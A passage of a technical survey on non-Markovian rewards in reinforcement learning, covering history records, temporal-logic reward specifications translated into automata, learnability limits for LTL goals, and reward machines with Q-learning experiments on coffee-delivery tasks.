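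In this example the mistake is harmless, because nothing the agent does after its first success affects the intended reward. A small change makes the mistake matter. Suppose instead that the goal is to light a lamp, and that each step with the lamp on reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent with the naive reward still earns 0.9 for every such step, so it lights the lamp and leaves it on forever. Under the intended reward, it gains 1 for the first lighting and then incurs penalties that also add up to 1 after discounting, so the plan is worth 0. An agent with the extra bit tries $b$ until the lamp comes on, then goes back to $s_0$. There it switches to $a$, which is less likely to light the lamp again, because another lighting would only add penalties. This plan is worth about 0.68. No stationary policy on the two original states can carry it out, because it takes $b$ in $s_0$ before the first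 success and $a$ afterwards.

### The smallest record that works

In general, a record of the past must hold enough to determine the reward. In their 1997 paper, Bacchus and colleagues also require that the present record and state determine the next record. Suppose a reward depends on whether a door was open two steps ago. A bit for "open two steps ago" determines today's reward, but updating it tomorrow requires knowing whether the door was open one step ago. The record therefore needs both bits.

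In the smallest record that meets both requirements, two histories share an enlarged state exactly when they end in the same original state and every possible continuation earns the same rewards after either history. The continuations include stopping at once, so the rewards the two histories earn now must also be equal.

Suppose that $g$ and $h$ are two such histories. They earn the same reward now, so their merged state has a single reward. If the same step follows both, the longer histories still have the same rewards on every continuation, so they also share an enlarged state, and the next record is well defined. The merged groups therefore form an equivalent MDP. No equivalent MDP can be smaller, because two histories that lead to the same enlarged state must have the same future rewards, and the rule has already merged every such pair. Thiébaux and colleagues prove this in full. In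 the first-achievement example, the rule sorts infinitely many histories into the four groups in the table.

In the book example, suppose the assistant loses 5 if it promises the book to Ana and then gives it to someone else. Giving it to Ben then earns 11 if there was no promise and 6 if there was one, so the state must distinguish those histories. A promise made on Monday and one made on Tuesday have the same consequences for every later reward, so the rule merges them. It ignores the colour of Ana's shirt for the same reason. The only entry left is a true-or-false record of whether the assistant promised Ana the book.

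What the state must record depends on the reward. If the penalty lapses once Ana releases the assistant from its promise, the state can treat a released promise the same as no promise. Once Ana has the book, the promise no longer affects the reward, so the designer can remove it from the state. If Ben gets the book, the designer can remove the promise only if the reward doesn't depend on a later apology. A designer who wants to reward apologies has to keep a record that the assistant broke its promise to Ana.

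The same rule applies to forgotten promises. Jan Narveson holds that a promise stops mattering when the promisee no longer cares. If the reward follows his view, the rule merges the history with a promise that everyone has forgotten and the history without one, but if the reward follows Hart's view, the rule keeps them separate. So once somebody has fixed the reward, recording the promise and ignoring the shirt is no longer an arbitrary choice. The rule cannot help anyone decide between Narveson and Hart, though, because the reward must reflect that decision before the rule applies.

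The state needs to distinguish two histories only if some possible continuation would be rewarded differently after each. If the book has burned, the assistant can no longer hand it to anybody, so the record of the promise can be dropped unless the reward also covers compensation. Finding every record that can be dropped may require a planner to look far ahead. Thiébaux and colleagues' method keeps a larger record, which also separates histories that differ only on continuations that can never happen. In some problems, the resulting model is exponentially bigger than the smallest one. In their experiments, though, the method often took less computing time than finding the smallest model.

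A designer who cares only about the best policy can sometimes leave more of the history out of the state. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather the risk of a delivery may outweigh the reward, so the best policy never attempts one, and those states don't need to record when the order came in. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) similarly treats two reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards, as equivalent if their best policies prescribe the same actions after every history. It defines the minimal machine as the one with the fewest nodes. The rule about continuations, by contrast, preserves the value of every policy, including bad ones. In the two-state example, before the lamp had a running cost, an agent with no record could already behave as well as possible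 and needed the bit only to get the values right.

Even the smallest record can be large. If a reward depends on whether something was true $k$ steps ago, the agent has to remember the answer for each of the last $k$ steps, and with $k = 20$ there are over a million combinations. For other rewards, no finite set of enlarged states is enough. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equal numbers of steps left and right. A running difference is a sufficient record for this, but it can grow without limit. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on counting how many times the agent has reached a state.

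### Paying out a score for a whole history

So far every step has had its own reward, but some objectives give a single score to a finished history. A judge might wait until a vaccination campaign is over and then rate its fairness from 0 to 10. Let $F(h)$ be such a score, and suppose that the judge can also score unfinished histories. The designer can then pay the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step has changed the score. Over $T$ steps the payments add up to

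$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[F(h_t) - F(h_{t-1})\big] = F(h_T) - F(h_0),$$

because each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting score $F(h_0)$ does not depend on what the agent does, so maximizing the expected sum of the payments is the same as maximizing the expected final score. If the agent discounts, the designer can divide the payment at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the effect, and then the record must include the time.

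*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) proves this for scores computed from a sequence of rewards. The record added to the state can always be a list of all past rewards, but that list grows with every step, and many scores need much less. If the score is the largest reward in the sequence, the record is the largest reward so far, and the agent gets credit only when a new reward exceeds it. If the score is the average, the record is the sum of the rewards and their count.

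Their smallest example has two steps, and the score is the lower of the two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a first reward of 1, the risky action has an expected score of 0.7 and the safe one a score of 0. After a first reward of −1, the score can't rise above −1, so the risky action can only lower it, to −1.1 on average. An agent that remembers the first reward can take the risk only after a 1, and it averages −0.15. Without that memory, the agent averages −0.2 if it always takes the risk and −0.5 if it never does. An earlier method without the extra record produced a policy that never takes the risk.

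Nägele and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed during the flight low. The record is the top speed so far, and the agent is penalized only when it exceeds that speed. These agents found better trade-offs between a good landing and a low top speed than agents penalized at every step for the square of their speed.

A designer could instead withhold all reward until the end. Brafman and colleagues do this by adding a "stop" action that ends the process and gives a reward based on the complete history. They admit that the reward then comes as a surprise, with nothing along the way to guide the agent. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for one common family of learning methods, the number of updates needed to correct the agent's estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

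Their remedy is to spread the final score over the steps that led to it. As long as each history's total stays the same, the best policies stay the same too. Ideally, each payment equals the change in the expected final score. Suppose an assistant loses 5 at the end of the year if it has broken its promise to Ana, and that it keeps such promises nine times in ten. Before it acts, its expected loss is 0.5. If it gives the book to Ben in March, the expected loss rises to 5, so it pays 4.5 in March for what it did in March. (The other 0.5 belongs to the moment when it made the promise and took on the risk of breaking it.)

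### What the theorem assumes

The definition of an equivalent MDP copies its transition probabilities from the original process, so it assumes that they depend only on the current state and action. If they also depend on history, using the whole history as the state still works, but a shorter record must also include whatever affects the transitions. For example, if people who have had one promise broken are slower to accept another, the assistant needs to remember the broken promise to predict what they will do, even if the reward no longer depends on it.

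The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the past correctly. Suppose the assistant misheard Ana and has no record of promising her the book. It will give the book to Ben, and it will incur the penalty if the reward depends on what really happened. The equation between the two values holds only for the true record. An agent that is unsure whether it made a promise faces a partially observable problem and has to weigh the probability that it did.

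Finally, the history so far must determine the reward. Thiébaux and colleagues exclude rules such as giving a reward now if the goal will be true at the next step, because the same history can lead to different futures. A designer therefore cannot reward an assistant at the time it makes a promise on the condition that it will later keep that promise, but can reward the assistant when it keeps the promise, because the history then includes both events.

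This assumption is harder to meet for gratitude, which can depend on why the benefactor acted. A formal history contains only what its states and actions describe. If they describe only outward behaviour, a kind helper and a calculating one can produce the same history, and no record built from it can distinguish them. The designer would first have to include the motive in the states or actions and find some way for the agent to observe it.

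## How does a temporal-logic formula become extra state?

The smallest record depends on the reward, so a designer has to state the reward before building the record. There are infinitely many histories, so no table can list a reward for each, and the designer needs a language for describing patterns in them, as Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) point out in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*.

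The usual choice is a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with words such as "since", "until" and "eventually". A reward function is then a short list of formulas $\varphi_i$, each with a number $r_i$. A history $h$ earns the numbers whose formulas are true of it:

$$R(h) = \sum_{i \,:\, h \,\models\, \varphi_i} r_i,$$

where $h \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true of $h$. From such a list, a program can build the record automatically.

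### Formulas about the past

Bacchus and colleagues used past temporal logic. Its formulas combine labels, which are true-or-false statements about a step, using "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Symbol | True at the present step if |
|---|---|---|
| previously $f$ | $\ominus f$ | there was an earlier step, and $f$ was true at the last one |
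| $f$ since $g$ | $f \,\mathsf{S}\, g$ | $g$ was true at some step up to now, and $f$ has been true at every step after it |
| once $f$ | $\Diamond f$ | $f$ was true at some step up to now |
| always $f$ | $\Box f$ | $f$ has been true at every step up to now |

The last two are abbreviations. "Once $f$" means "true since $f$", and "always $f$" means "not once not $f$".

Let $r$ be the label "someone asks for coffee" and $d$ the label "the robot delivers coffee". A delivery within $k$ steps of a request is then

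$$d \wedge (\ominus r \vee \ominus^2 r \vee \cdots \vee \ominus^k r),$$

where $\ominus^k$ stands for $k$ repetitions of "previously". This formula has a loophole. It is true of every delivery in the period, so a robot can earn the reward twice by bringing two cups for one request. To reward only the first cup, the designer can add $\ominus(\neg d \,\mathsf{S}\, r)$, which means that at the previous step there had been a request and no delivery since. With $k = 2$, the whole formula is

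$$\varphi = d \wedge \ominus(\neg d \,\mathsf{S}\, r) \wedge (\ominus r \vee \ominus\ominus r).$$

### One variable for each temporal part

In their 1997 paper, Bacchus and colleagues turn such a formula into extra state by adding true-or-false variables, each of which tracks one part of the formula. The set of variables has to meet the two requirements that the last section gave for any record:

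1. **Sufficiency.** The present labels and variables determine whether the formula is true.
2. **Dynamic closure.** The present labels and variables determine the value of every variable at the next step.

To find a set that meets both, take every part of the formula whose main operator is temporal, and put "previously" in front of it unless it already starts that way. The extra "previously" is there because the model computes each variable from the step before. "Always $f$" depends partly on whether $f$ is true now, whereas "previously always $f$" depends only on earlier steps. The updates then follow from a rule that splits "since" into a present part and a past part:

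$$f \,\mathsf{S}\, g \;\equiv\; g \vee \big(f \wedge \ominus(f \,\mathsf{S}\, g)\big).$$

In words, either $g$ is true now, or $f$ is true now and "$f$ since $g$" was already true one step ago.

For the coffee formula, the method gives three variables: $u = \ominus(\neg d \,\mathsf{S}\, r)$, $v = \ominus r$ and $w = \ominus\ominus r$. The reward is due when $d \wedge u \wedge (v \vee w)$ is true. The values at the next step are

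$$u' = r \vee (\neg d \wedge u), \qquad v' = r, \qquad w' = v.$$

The variable $u$ records whether an order is outstanding. A designer would otherwise have to think of adding this variable to the state. All three variables start false because the first step has no step before it. Here are their values over five steps.

| Step | Event | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Reward due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | false | false | false | no |
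| 2 | delivery | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | delivery | false | false | true | no |
| 4 | request | false | false | false | no |
| 5 | nothing | true | true | false | no |

At step 3, $w$ is true because there was a request two steps earlier, but $u$ is false because the first cup has already met that request. The request at step 4 is still open after step 5. If the coffee arrives only at step 7, $u$ will be true but $v$ and $w$ will both be false, so the robot will be too late.

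The translation adds no more variables than the formulas have temporal operators. The number of states can still grow quickly, since $m$ variables have up to $2^m$ combinations of values, and "within $k$ steps" is shorthand for a formula that needs $k$ variables. The resulting record is also not always the smallest possible. The three coffee variables have eight combinations, but a record with three values would be enough: an unserved request from one step ago, an unserved request from two steps ago, or neither. Bacchus and colleagues accepted this redundancy because they had in mind planners that work with decision trees over variables. Such a planner never lists the states one by one, and it can often leave out a variable where it doesn't affect the best action.

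### Rewriting the formula at every step

Thiébaux and colleagues start from formulas about the future. They add a special symbol, written here as *pay*, which means that the agent receives the reward now. With $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step", $\Box$ for "always from now on" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until", a reward for the first delivery after each request (with no time limit) is

$$F = \Box\big(r \rightarrow \bigcirc\, G\big), \qquad G = \neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; (d \wedge \textit{pay}).$$

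In words, the first delivery after any request earns the reward. The formula's "until" is weak, so it does not require a delivery ever to come.

A procedure called formula progression takes the formula through the history one step at a time. At each step, it fills in the labels that are true now and assumes that no reward is due. If this makes the formula false, the reward must be due. The part of the formula about later steps carries over to the next step.

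In the same five steps, the request at step 1 leaves $F \wedge G$ for the future. At step 2 there is a delivery, and $G$ would be false without a reward, so the agent receives one. That satisfies $G$, leaving only $F$. The delivery at step 3 has no effect on $F$, so it earns no reward. The request at step 4 adds $G$ again, and $G$ remains after step 5 because nothing happens at that step.

The leftover formula records an earlier request as a condition on what happens next. Here the formula is always either $F$ or $F \wedge G$, which gives the same information as the variable $u$.

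Thiébaux and colleagues remark that the two styles suit different rewards. Letting children have dessert because they have been good all day is naturally written as a formula about the past, while promises, such as a film if they tidy their room, fit formulas about the future better. The future style also allows mistakes that the past style rules out, such as giving a reward now for something that will happen at the next step. Their software can report such a mistake only once a leftover formula has become impossible to satisfy.

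Progression produces the larger record described in the last section, which also separates histories that differ only on impossible continuations. For example, progression still keeps $G$ even if the coffee machine has broken for good. Thiébaux and colleagues call the resulting model "blind minimal" because it is the smallest that a planner can build without looking ahead. Accepting the larger record lets a planner build states only as it reaches them, stop when time runs out, and still have a usable plan.

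### Which method suits which problem?

Thiébaux and colleagues built NMRDPP, the first software for solving NMRDPs, and used it to compare four methods. Two come from the 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues. The first is a simple method that records the truth of every part of the formula, and the second works out which parts matter before building the smallest model. The other two are the temporal variables of 1997 and Thiébaux and colleagues' own rewriting method. The table gives the results for four kinds of reward on hand-made problems with up to 12 conditions. Its second column shows how much larger the smallest equivalent MDP is than the original process.

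| Reward for | Growth with $n$ conditions | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first time all $n$ are true | constant factor | temporal variables | smallest model |
| all $n$ in sequence from the start | in proportion to $n$ | rewriting | temporal variables |
| any two neighbours in the list, one after the other | polynomial | temporal variables | rewriting |
| all $n$ having been true $n$ steps ago | $2^n$ | temporal variables | smallest model |

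Temporal variables were nearly always fastest until the computer ran out of memory. It had 500 megabytes, so the exact limits are long out of date. Rewriting did best on long sequences of events because it takes the events one at a time, whereas the methods based on past formulas break a sequence into parts and then have to recover the order. Rewriting also did best when many conditions earned the same reward. In that case, even the method designed to build the smallest model did not, because it recorded which condition had earned the reward when only the amount mattered.

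For rewards that follow a request, rewriting is better when requests are rare, because it leaves $F$ unchanged and there is nothing to track. Temporal variables are better when requests are common but deliveries are rarely possible or worthwhile, because the planner can ignore history that matters only if a delivery occurs. The simple method was often ten times slower than the one that looks for the smallest model, and is not recommended.

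The wording of a formula mattered more than the probabilities in the environment. For example, "all $n$ conditions were true $n$ steps ago" and "the first was true $n$ steps ago, and the second was true $n$ steps ago, and so on" are equivalent, but the second has $n$ times as many temporal parts and took longer to process.

### From finite histories to finite automata

More recent work mostly uses future-time logics over finite histories, the basic one being LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces). *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistive robot that earns 100 if its patient takes some medicine, but not before lunch. In LTLf, the condition is "eventually medicine, and no medicine until lunch".

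Each such formula translates into a finite automaton, a device with finitely many internal states that changes state as it reads labels. Some of its states are accepting, and the automaton is in one of them exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. The one for the medicine has three main states:

- It starts in $q_0$ and stays there while the patient has had neither lunch nor medicine.
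- Lunch without medicine takes it to $q_1$, where it waits.
- Medicine then takes it to $q_2$, which is accepting. If the patient has both at the same step, it goes straight from $q_0$ to $q_2$.

If the patient takes the medicine before lunch, no later event can make the formula true. Once the automaton reaches $q_2$, it stays there, so the robot would also earn 100 at every later step. To reward only the first dose, the designer has to add a condition to the formula that the dose comes at the last step of the history so far.

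LTLf has a gap, which past temporal logic shares. Neither can express that a goal has been true at every step of a history with an even number of steps, though a record with one bit for the goal and one for odd or even would be enough. Brafman and colleagues therefore use LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which adds regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns with repetition. With $p$ for permission and $e$ for entering a restricted area, this pattern requires a fresh permission before every entry:

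$$\big((\neg e)^*;\; p;\; (\neg e)^*;\; e\big)^*;\; (\neg e)^*$$

The semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times".

A formula about the future can have a surprising meaning when the reward depends on the history so far. Take the formula "every request for coffee is eventually followed by coffee". After each step, it is true if no request is still open, so the agent earns the reward at every step when nobody is waiting for coffee, even if nobody has asked for any.

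The automaton supplies the record. Let $q$ be its current state, $L(s,a)$ the labels of the present step and $\delta$ the rule that gives its next state. The enlarged state is the pair $(q, s)$, and its transition probabilities are

$$P'\big((q', s') \mid (q, s), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s,a)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives the formula's reward whenever $q'$ is an accepting state. Computer scientists call this combined process the product of the MDP and the automaton. It is an equivalent MDP in the sense of the last section. Removing $q$ gives back the original state, and the original probabilities carry over because the automaton has exactly one next state for each set of labels. With several formulas, the enlarged state contains one automaton state for each.

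Camacho and colleagues did this for ordinary planning software by splitting each step into three: the agent acts, the automata update, and the agent receives its reward. They replaced the discount factor $\gamma$ with its cube root, so that three of the new steps discount a reward as much as one original step.

The automaton for an LTLf or LDLf formula can be very large. The standard translation first builds an automaton that may have several possible next states. Each of its states is a set of parts of the formula, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Making the next state unique can require one new state for every set of old states, which adds a second exponential. A formula with five parts could in principle lead to $2^5 = 32$ states at first and then to $2^{32}$, about four billion. Brafman and colleagues report that the automata are usually manageable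 in practice, and a standard algorithm shrinks each one to its smallest form. Formulas about the past avoid the second exponential because $m$ temporal variables have at most $2^m$ combinations of values, and each variable already has a unique next value.

Brafman and colleagues prove that if every automaton is as small as possible, so is their combination, which means a designer can add a new reward formula without rebuilding the rest. The result assumes that the model must track separately whether each formula is satisfied. When two formulas earn the same reward, a smaller record may be enough, as in the case where the older method failed.

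### Goals without a deadline

Some goals concern an endless future. "Always eventually clean the kitchen" means that however much time has passed, the agent will clean the kitchen again. No finite history shows whether the agent has succeeded, so there is no step at which a designer could reward success, and the history so far no longer determines the reward.

The original linear temporal logic, LTL, describes such endless sequences. Its formulas also translate into finite automata, but these accept or reject an endless run according to which states they visit infinitely often. The product with the MDP works as before. The remaining problem is to find rewards that lead an agent to the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

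Discounted rewards cannot do this in general. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a policy that has a 0.9 chance of reaching it at the next step, and otherwise never does, is worth 0.81. A policy that is certain to reach it after ten steps is worth only about 0.35. Someone who wants the agent to reach the goal eventually should prefer the second policy. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example but fail for a longer delay, and the designer usually doesn't know the delays in advance.

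*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the long-run average reward per step instead. In its example, a car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and the aim is to visit the station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the present move, a car that makes one trip and then stays put forever has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves, because one trip doesn't change the average over infinitely many steps. Such a reward therefore can't make one visit better than none. The paper solves this with a reward machine, a finite automaton that gives rewards as it changes state. The machine tracks whether the car has visited the station never, once or more often, and gives a reward of 1 per step only after exactly one visit.

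The paper proves that every LTL goal has a suitable reward machine, which the designer can construct without knowing the transition probabilities. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that in a finite MDP with bounded rewards, some stationary policy earns the best long-run average. A finite record is therefore enough even for these goals.

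Learning the policy from experience is harder. The usual guarantee is that, in any environment, a learner will probably have a nearly best policy after a number of trials that depends only on the size of the problem and the precision required. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this guarantee is possible only for goals that are always settled within some fixed number of steps, such as "true for the next two steps". It is therefore impossible for "eventually $h$" and "never $q$". A promise to repay a loan, with no date set, has the form "eventually $h$".

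The argument uses two environments that look the same at the start. In both, an agent is in state $g$ and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal $h$ with a small probability $p$, and action 2 leads to a dead end $q$ with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in $g$. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that keeps choosing the right action reaches $h$ with probability 1, and one that keeps choosing the wrong action never does. Until the learner has seen a transition out of $g$, it can only guess which action is right.

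The chance of having seen this after $N$ trials is at most $1 - (1-p)^N$. To keep the probability of a bad policy below $\delta$, the learner needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 160 trials if $p$ is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The learner doesn't know $p$, so no number of trials is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues tested existing learning algorithms with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and found that they needed many more samples as $p$ fell.

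Discounting makes the problem unimportant. If $p$ is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.9, even the right action is worth only about 0.000009, so a wrong guess loses at most that much. Under "eventually $h$", success after a million steps counts as much as immediate success, and a wrong guess loses the full value.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but a designer can work around this by setting a deadline, since a goal with the condition "within 100 steps" is settled after a fixed number of steps. A guarantee is also possible if the learner knows the smallest transition probability. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also proves that some LTL goals allow no general guarantee, but notes that existing algorithms work well in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a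 learner can approach the best policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take to get close.

### Degrees of success

A formula that is only true or false gives a learner little guidance, because an agent that nearly succeeds gets the same reward as one that does nothing useful. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces truth values with numbers between 0 and 1. In a standard task, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright on it. The label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls steadily to 0 at a lean of 0.209 radians. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. "Eventually" takes the largest value so far, and "always" takes the smallest.

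A finite automaton with registers, which they call a quantitative reward monitor, computes these values as the agent acts. The registers store numbers such as the smallest value so far. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of automaton states grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. The registers also hold part of the record, so this count alone can't fairly be compared with a double exponential. Suppose the pole is upright after the same number of steps in two runs. In the first, it leaned badly earlier and "balanced" fell to 0.3. In the second, "balanced" never fell below 0.9. The automaton is in the same state in both runs, yet "always balanced" is worth 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

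The enlarged state in their definition contains only the environment's state and the automaton's state. For the reward to be Markovian, the enlarged state must also include the registers, just as the state of the simulated spacecraft in the last section had to include its top speed so far. The registers can take any value between 0 and 1, so the record is short but can now take infinitely many values.

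Adalat and Belardinelli compared their quantitative monitors with true-or-false monitors and handwritten rewards in 12 simulated tasks. They scored each agent by how much of the task it had completed at the end of an episode, averaged over training. The quantitative monitors did better than the true-or-false ones in 11 tasks. The largest gain was in swinging up a two-part pendulum, where completion rose from 5% to 95%. The exception was a small grid world called Frozen Lake, where the quantitative monitor scored 59% and the true-or-false one 62%. They explain that distance to the goal can mislead an agent in such grids because it ignores obstacles. The handwritten rewards still did better than the quantitative monitors in nine tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, and some of them used information that the monitors did not have.

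Newer work still uses the product construction. *DeepDFA* (2026) brings automata from temporal logic into deep learning and tracks the automaton's state to handle non-Markovian rewards. *Do It for HER* (2026) moves to first-order temporal logic, which can also describe objects and their properties, so one formula can cover every request instead of a particular one. The rewards in its product are also Markovian, because the automaton's state records the part of the history they depend on.

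## How does a reward machine work?

The automata in the last section only track whether a formula is true, and the designer attaches the rewards separately. A reward machine builds the rewards into the automaton. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines with a practical argument. Most learning agents receive a number after each action and have to work out by trial and error what determines it. But somebody wrote the program that computes those numbers, so the designer may as well give it to the agent.

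### The parts of the machine

A simple reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set $U$ of internal states, each of which stands for a stage of the task, such as "no coffee yet"
- a starting state $u_0$
- a set of labels, such as "coffee", "office" and "decoration"
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which gives the next internal state
- a reward function $\delta_r$, which gives the reward for the step.

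A labelling function $L$ connects the machine to the environment. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, $L(s,a,s')$ is the set of labels that are true of that step. The machine then moves and pays as follows:

$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big), \qquad r = \delta_r\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

In the 2018 definition, the labels depended only on the state the agent arrived in. In *Reward Machines*, a longer paper by the same group, they can also depend on the action, so a label can mark an act such as making a promise. The longer paper also adds terminal states, which end the task. Both papers define a more general machine that outputs a reward function instead of a single number. The 2018 version has one function for each transition, and the later version has one, $R_u(s,a,s')$, for each internal state. A designer needs the general machine when the reward depends partly on details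 that the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

A reward machine can give a reward for a change of state, so it can reward only the first dose of medicine in the last section's example, without the extra condition the formula needed.

### Fetching the coffee

The standard example is an office drawn as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time. It picks up coffee by stepping onto a coffee machine, delivers it by stepping onto the square marked as the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking anything, and the reward machine for it has two internal states and a terminal state.

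| Internal state | Labels of the step | Next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee) | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

Parac and colleagues trace a short successful route, with squares numbered by column and row.

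| Move | Square | Labels | Internal state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 6) | none | $u_0$ | – |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | $u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | $u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | end | 1 |

The agent stands on square (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time and down the second time, so a policy with one fixed move per square cannot follow this route. A policy that also uses the machine's internal state can choose both moves, because $((4,6), u_0)$ and $((4,6), u_1)$ are different pairs. If the agent had walked straight down from the start, it would have reached the office in two moves with the machine still in $u_0$, and earned nothing.

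### One experience, many updates

An agent can learn this task by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action. Here the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,u,a)$ for every environment state, internal state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,u,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a)\Big].$$

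The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the task, no future reward remains, so the term with $\gamma$ is zero. This is ordinary Q-learning on the product of the environment and the automaton.

It wastes experience, however. Suppose the agent wanders from (4, 5) down into the office before it has any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning learns only that this move earned nothing in $u_0$. But the agent has the machine, so it can work out that the same move would have earned 1 in $u_1$. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update the estimates for every internal state $\bar u$ after each real step:

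$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\Big[\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a') - Q(s,\bar u,a)\Big],$$

where $\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s'))$ and $\bar r = \delta_r(\bar u, L(s,a,s'))$ are the next internal state and the reward that the machine would have given if it had been in $\bar u$.

For example, if all estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the accidental visit to the office raises the estimate for going down from (4, 5) in $u_1$ to 0.5. The next time the agent moves from (4, 6) to (4, 5), the estimate for that move in $u_1$ rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, so the agent is learning how to deliver coffee before it has ever picked any up.

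The imagined experiences are as good as real ones because the environment works the same way in every internal state. The square the agent reaches depends on where it was and how it moved, not on whether it has coffee. *Reward Machines* uses this to show that the standard convergence proof for Q-learning still applies, so the agent's policy approaches the best one as long as it keeps trying every action everywhere. If the dynamics did depend on history, the imagined experiences could be wrong. Suppose a robot moves more slowly when it carries a full cup, but the environment state does not show whether it has one. Moves made without coffee would then give it false estimates for moves made with coffee.

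The same method works across tasks. In the 2018 paper, the agent learns to deliver coffee, to patrol four marked squares, and to deliver both coffee and mail. The reward machines for these tasks have 4, 4 and 5 internal states, so each step updates 13 sets of estimates. Reaching the office doesn't help with the patrol, but it improves the estimates for both deliveries.

The group also tried two other ways of using the machine. In the hierarchical one, the agent learns a separate policy for each change of internal state, such as getting from $u_0$ to $u_1$ as fast as possible, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. The agent learns quickly this way, but it optimizes each step separately, so it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter.

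The other method gives the agent extra rewards, which a program computes from the machine alone. In the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gets 0.09 for each step in $u_0$ and 0.1 for each step in $u_1$. It even gets 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. The best policies still stay the same, because the extra rewards cancel out over time, like the score differences in an earlier section, except for 0.9 that they add to every policy's discounted return.

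### The original experiments

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on four office tasks, with 30 independent runs of 50,000 steps. The agents that reused experience soon found the best policy for every task. Hierarchical agents settled on slightly longer routes, and ordinary Q-learning had not found the best policies by the end. The agents that reused experience also did best on ten crafting tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, and on ten tasks in which a neural network steers a ball to touch other moving balls in a given order.

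The graphs make the hierarchical agents look worse than they were because they show discounted reward. An agent that takes 104 steps on a task that needs only 100 scores $0.9^4$, or 0.66, of the maximum. *Reward Machines* switches to average reward per step, which gives the same agent 0.96 of the maximum. In 60 new runs scored this way, reuse still reached the best policies in the office, and the hierarchical agents still fell slightly short.

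The longer paper also tests a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. Over 20 runs, robots that reused experience completed an average of 9 laps in 1,000 steps, while hierarchical robots completed about 6. The hierarchical robots ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, whereas those that reused experience learned to brake before turning. A robot that used neither method did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

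Reusing experience does not always work best. In another task, the robot received its reward of 1,000 only when it reached a distant point after passing several others in order. The hierarchical robots reached it in under 90 steps. Those that reused experience took 120 steps in some runs and were unreliable, because they rarely reached the distant point by accident and so had little useful experience to reuse.

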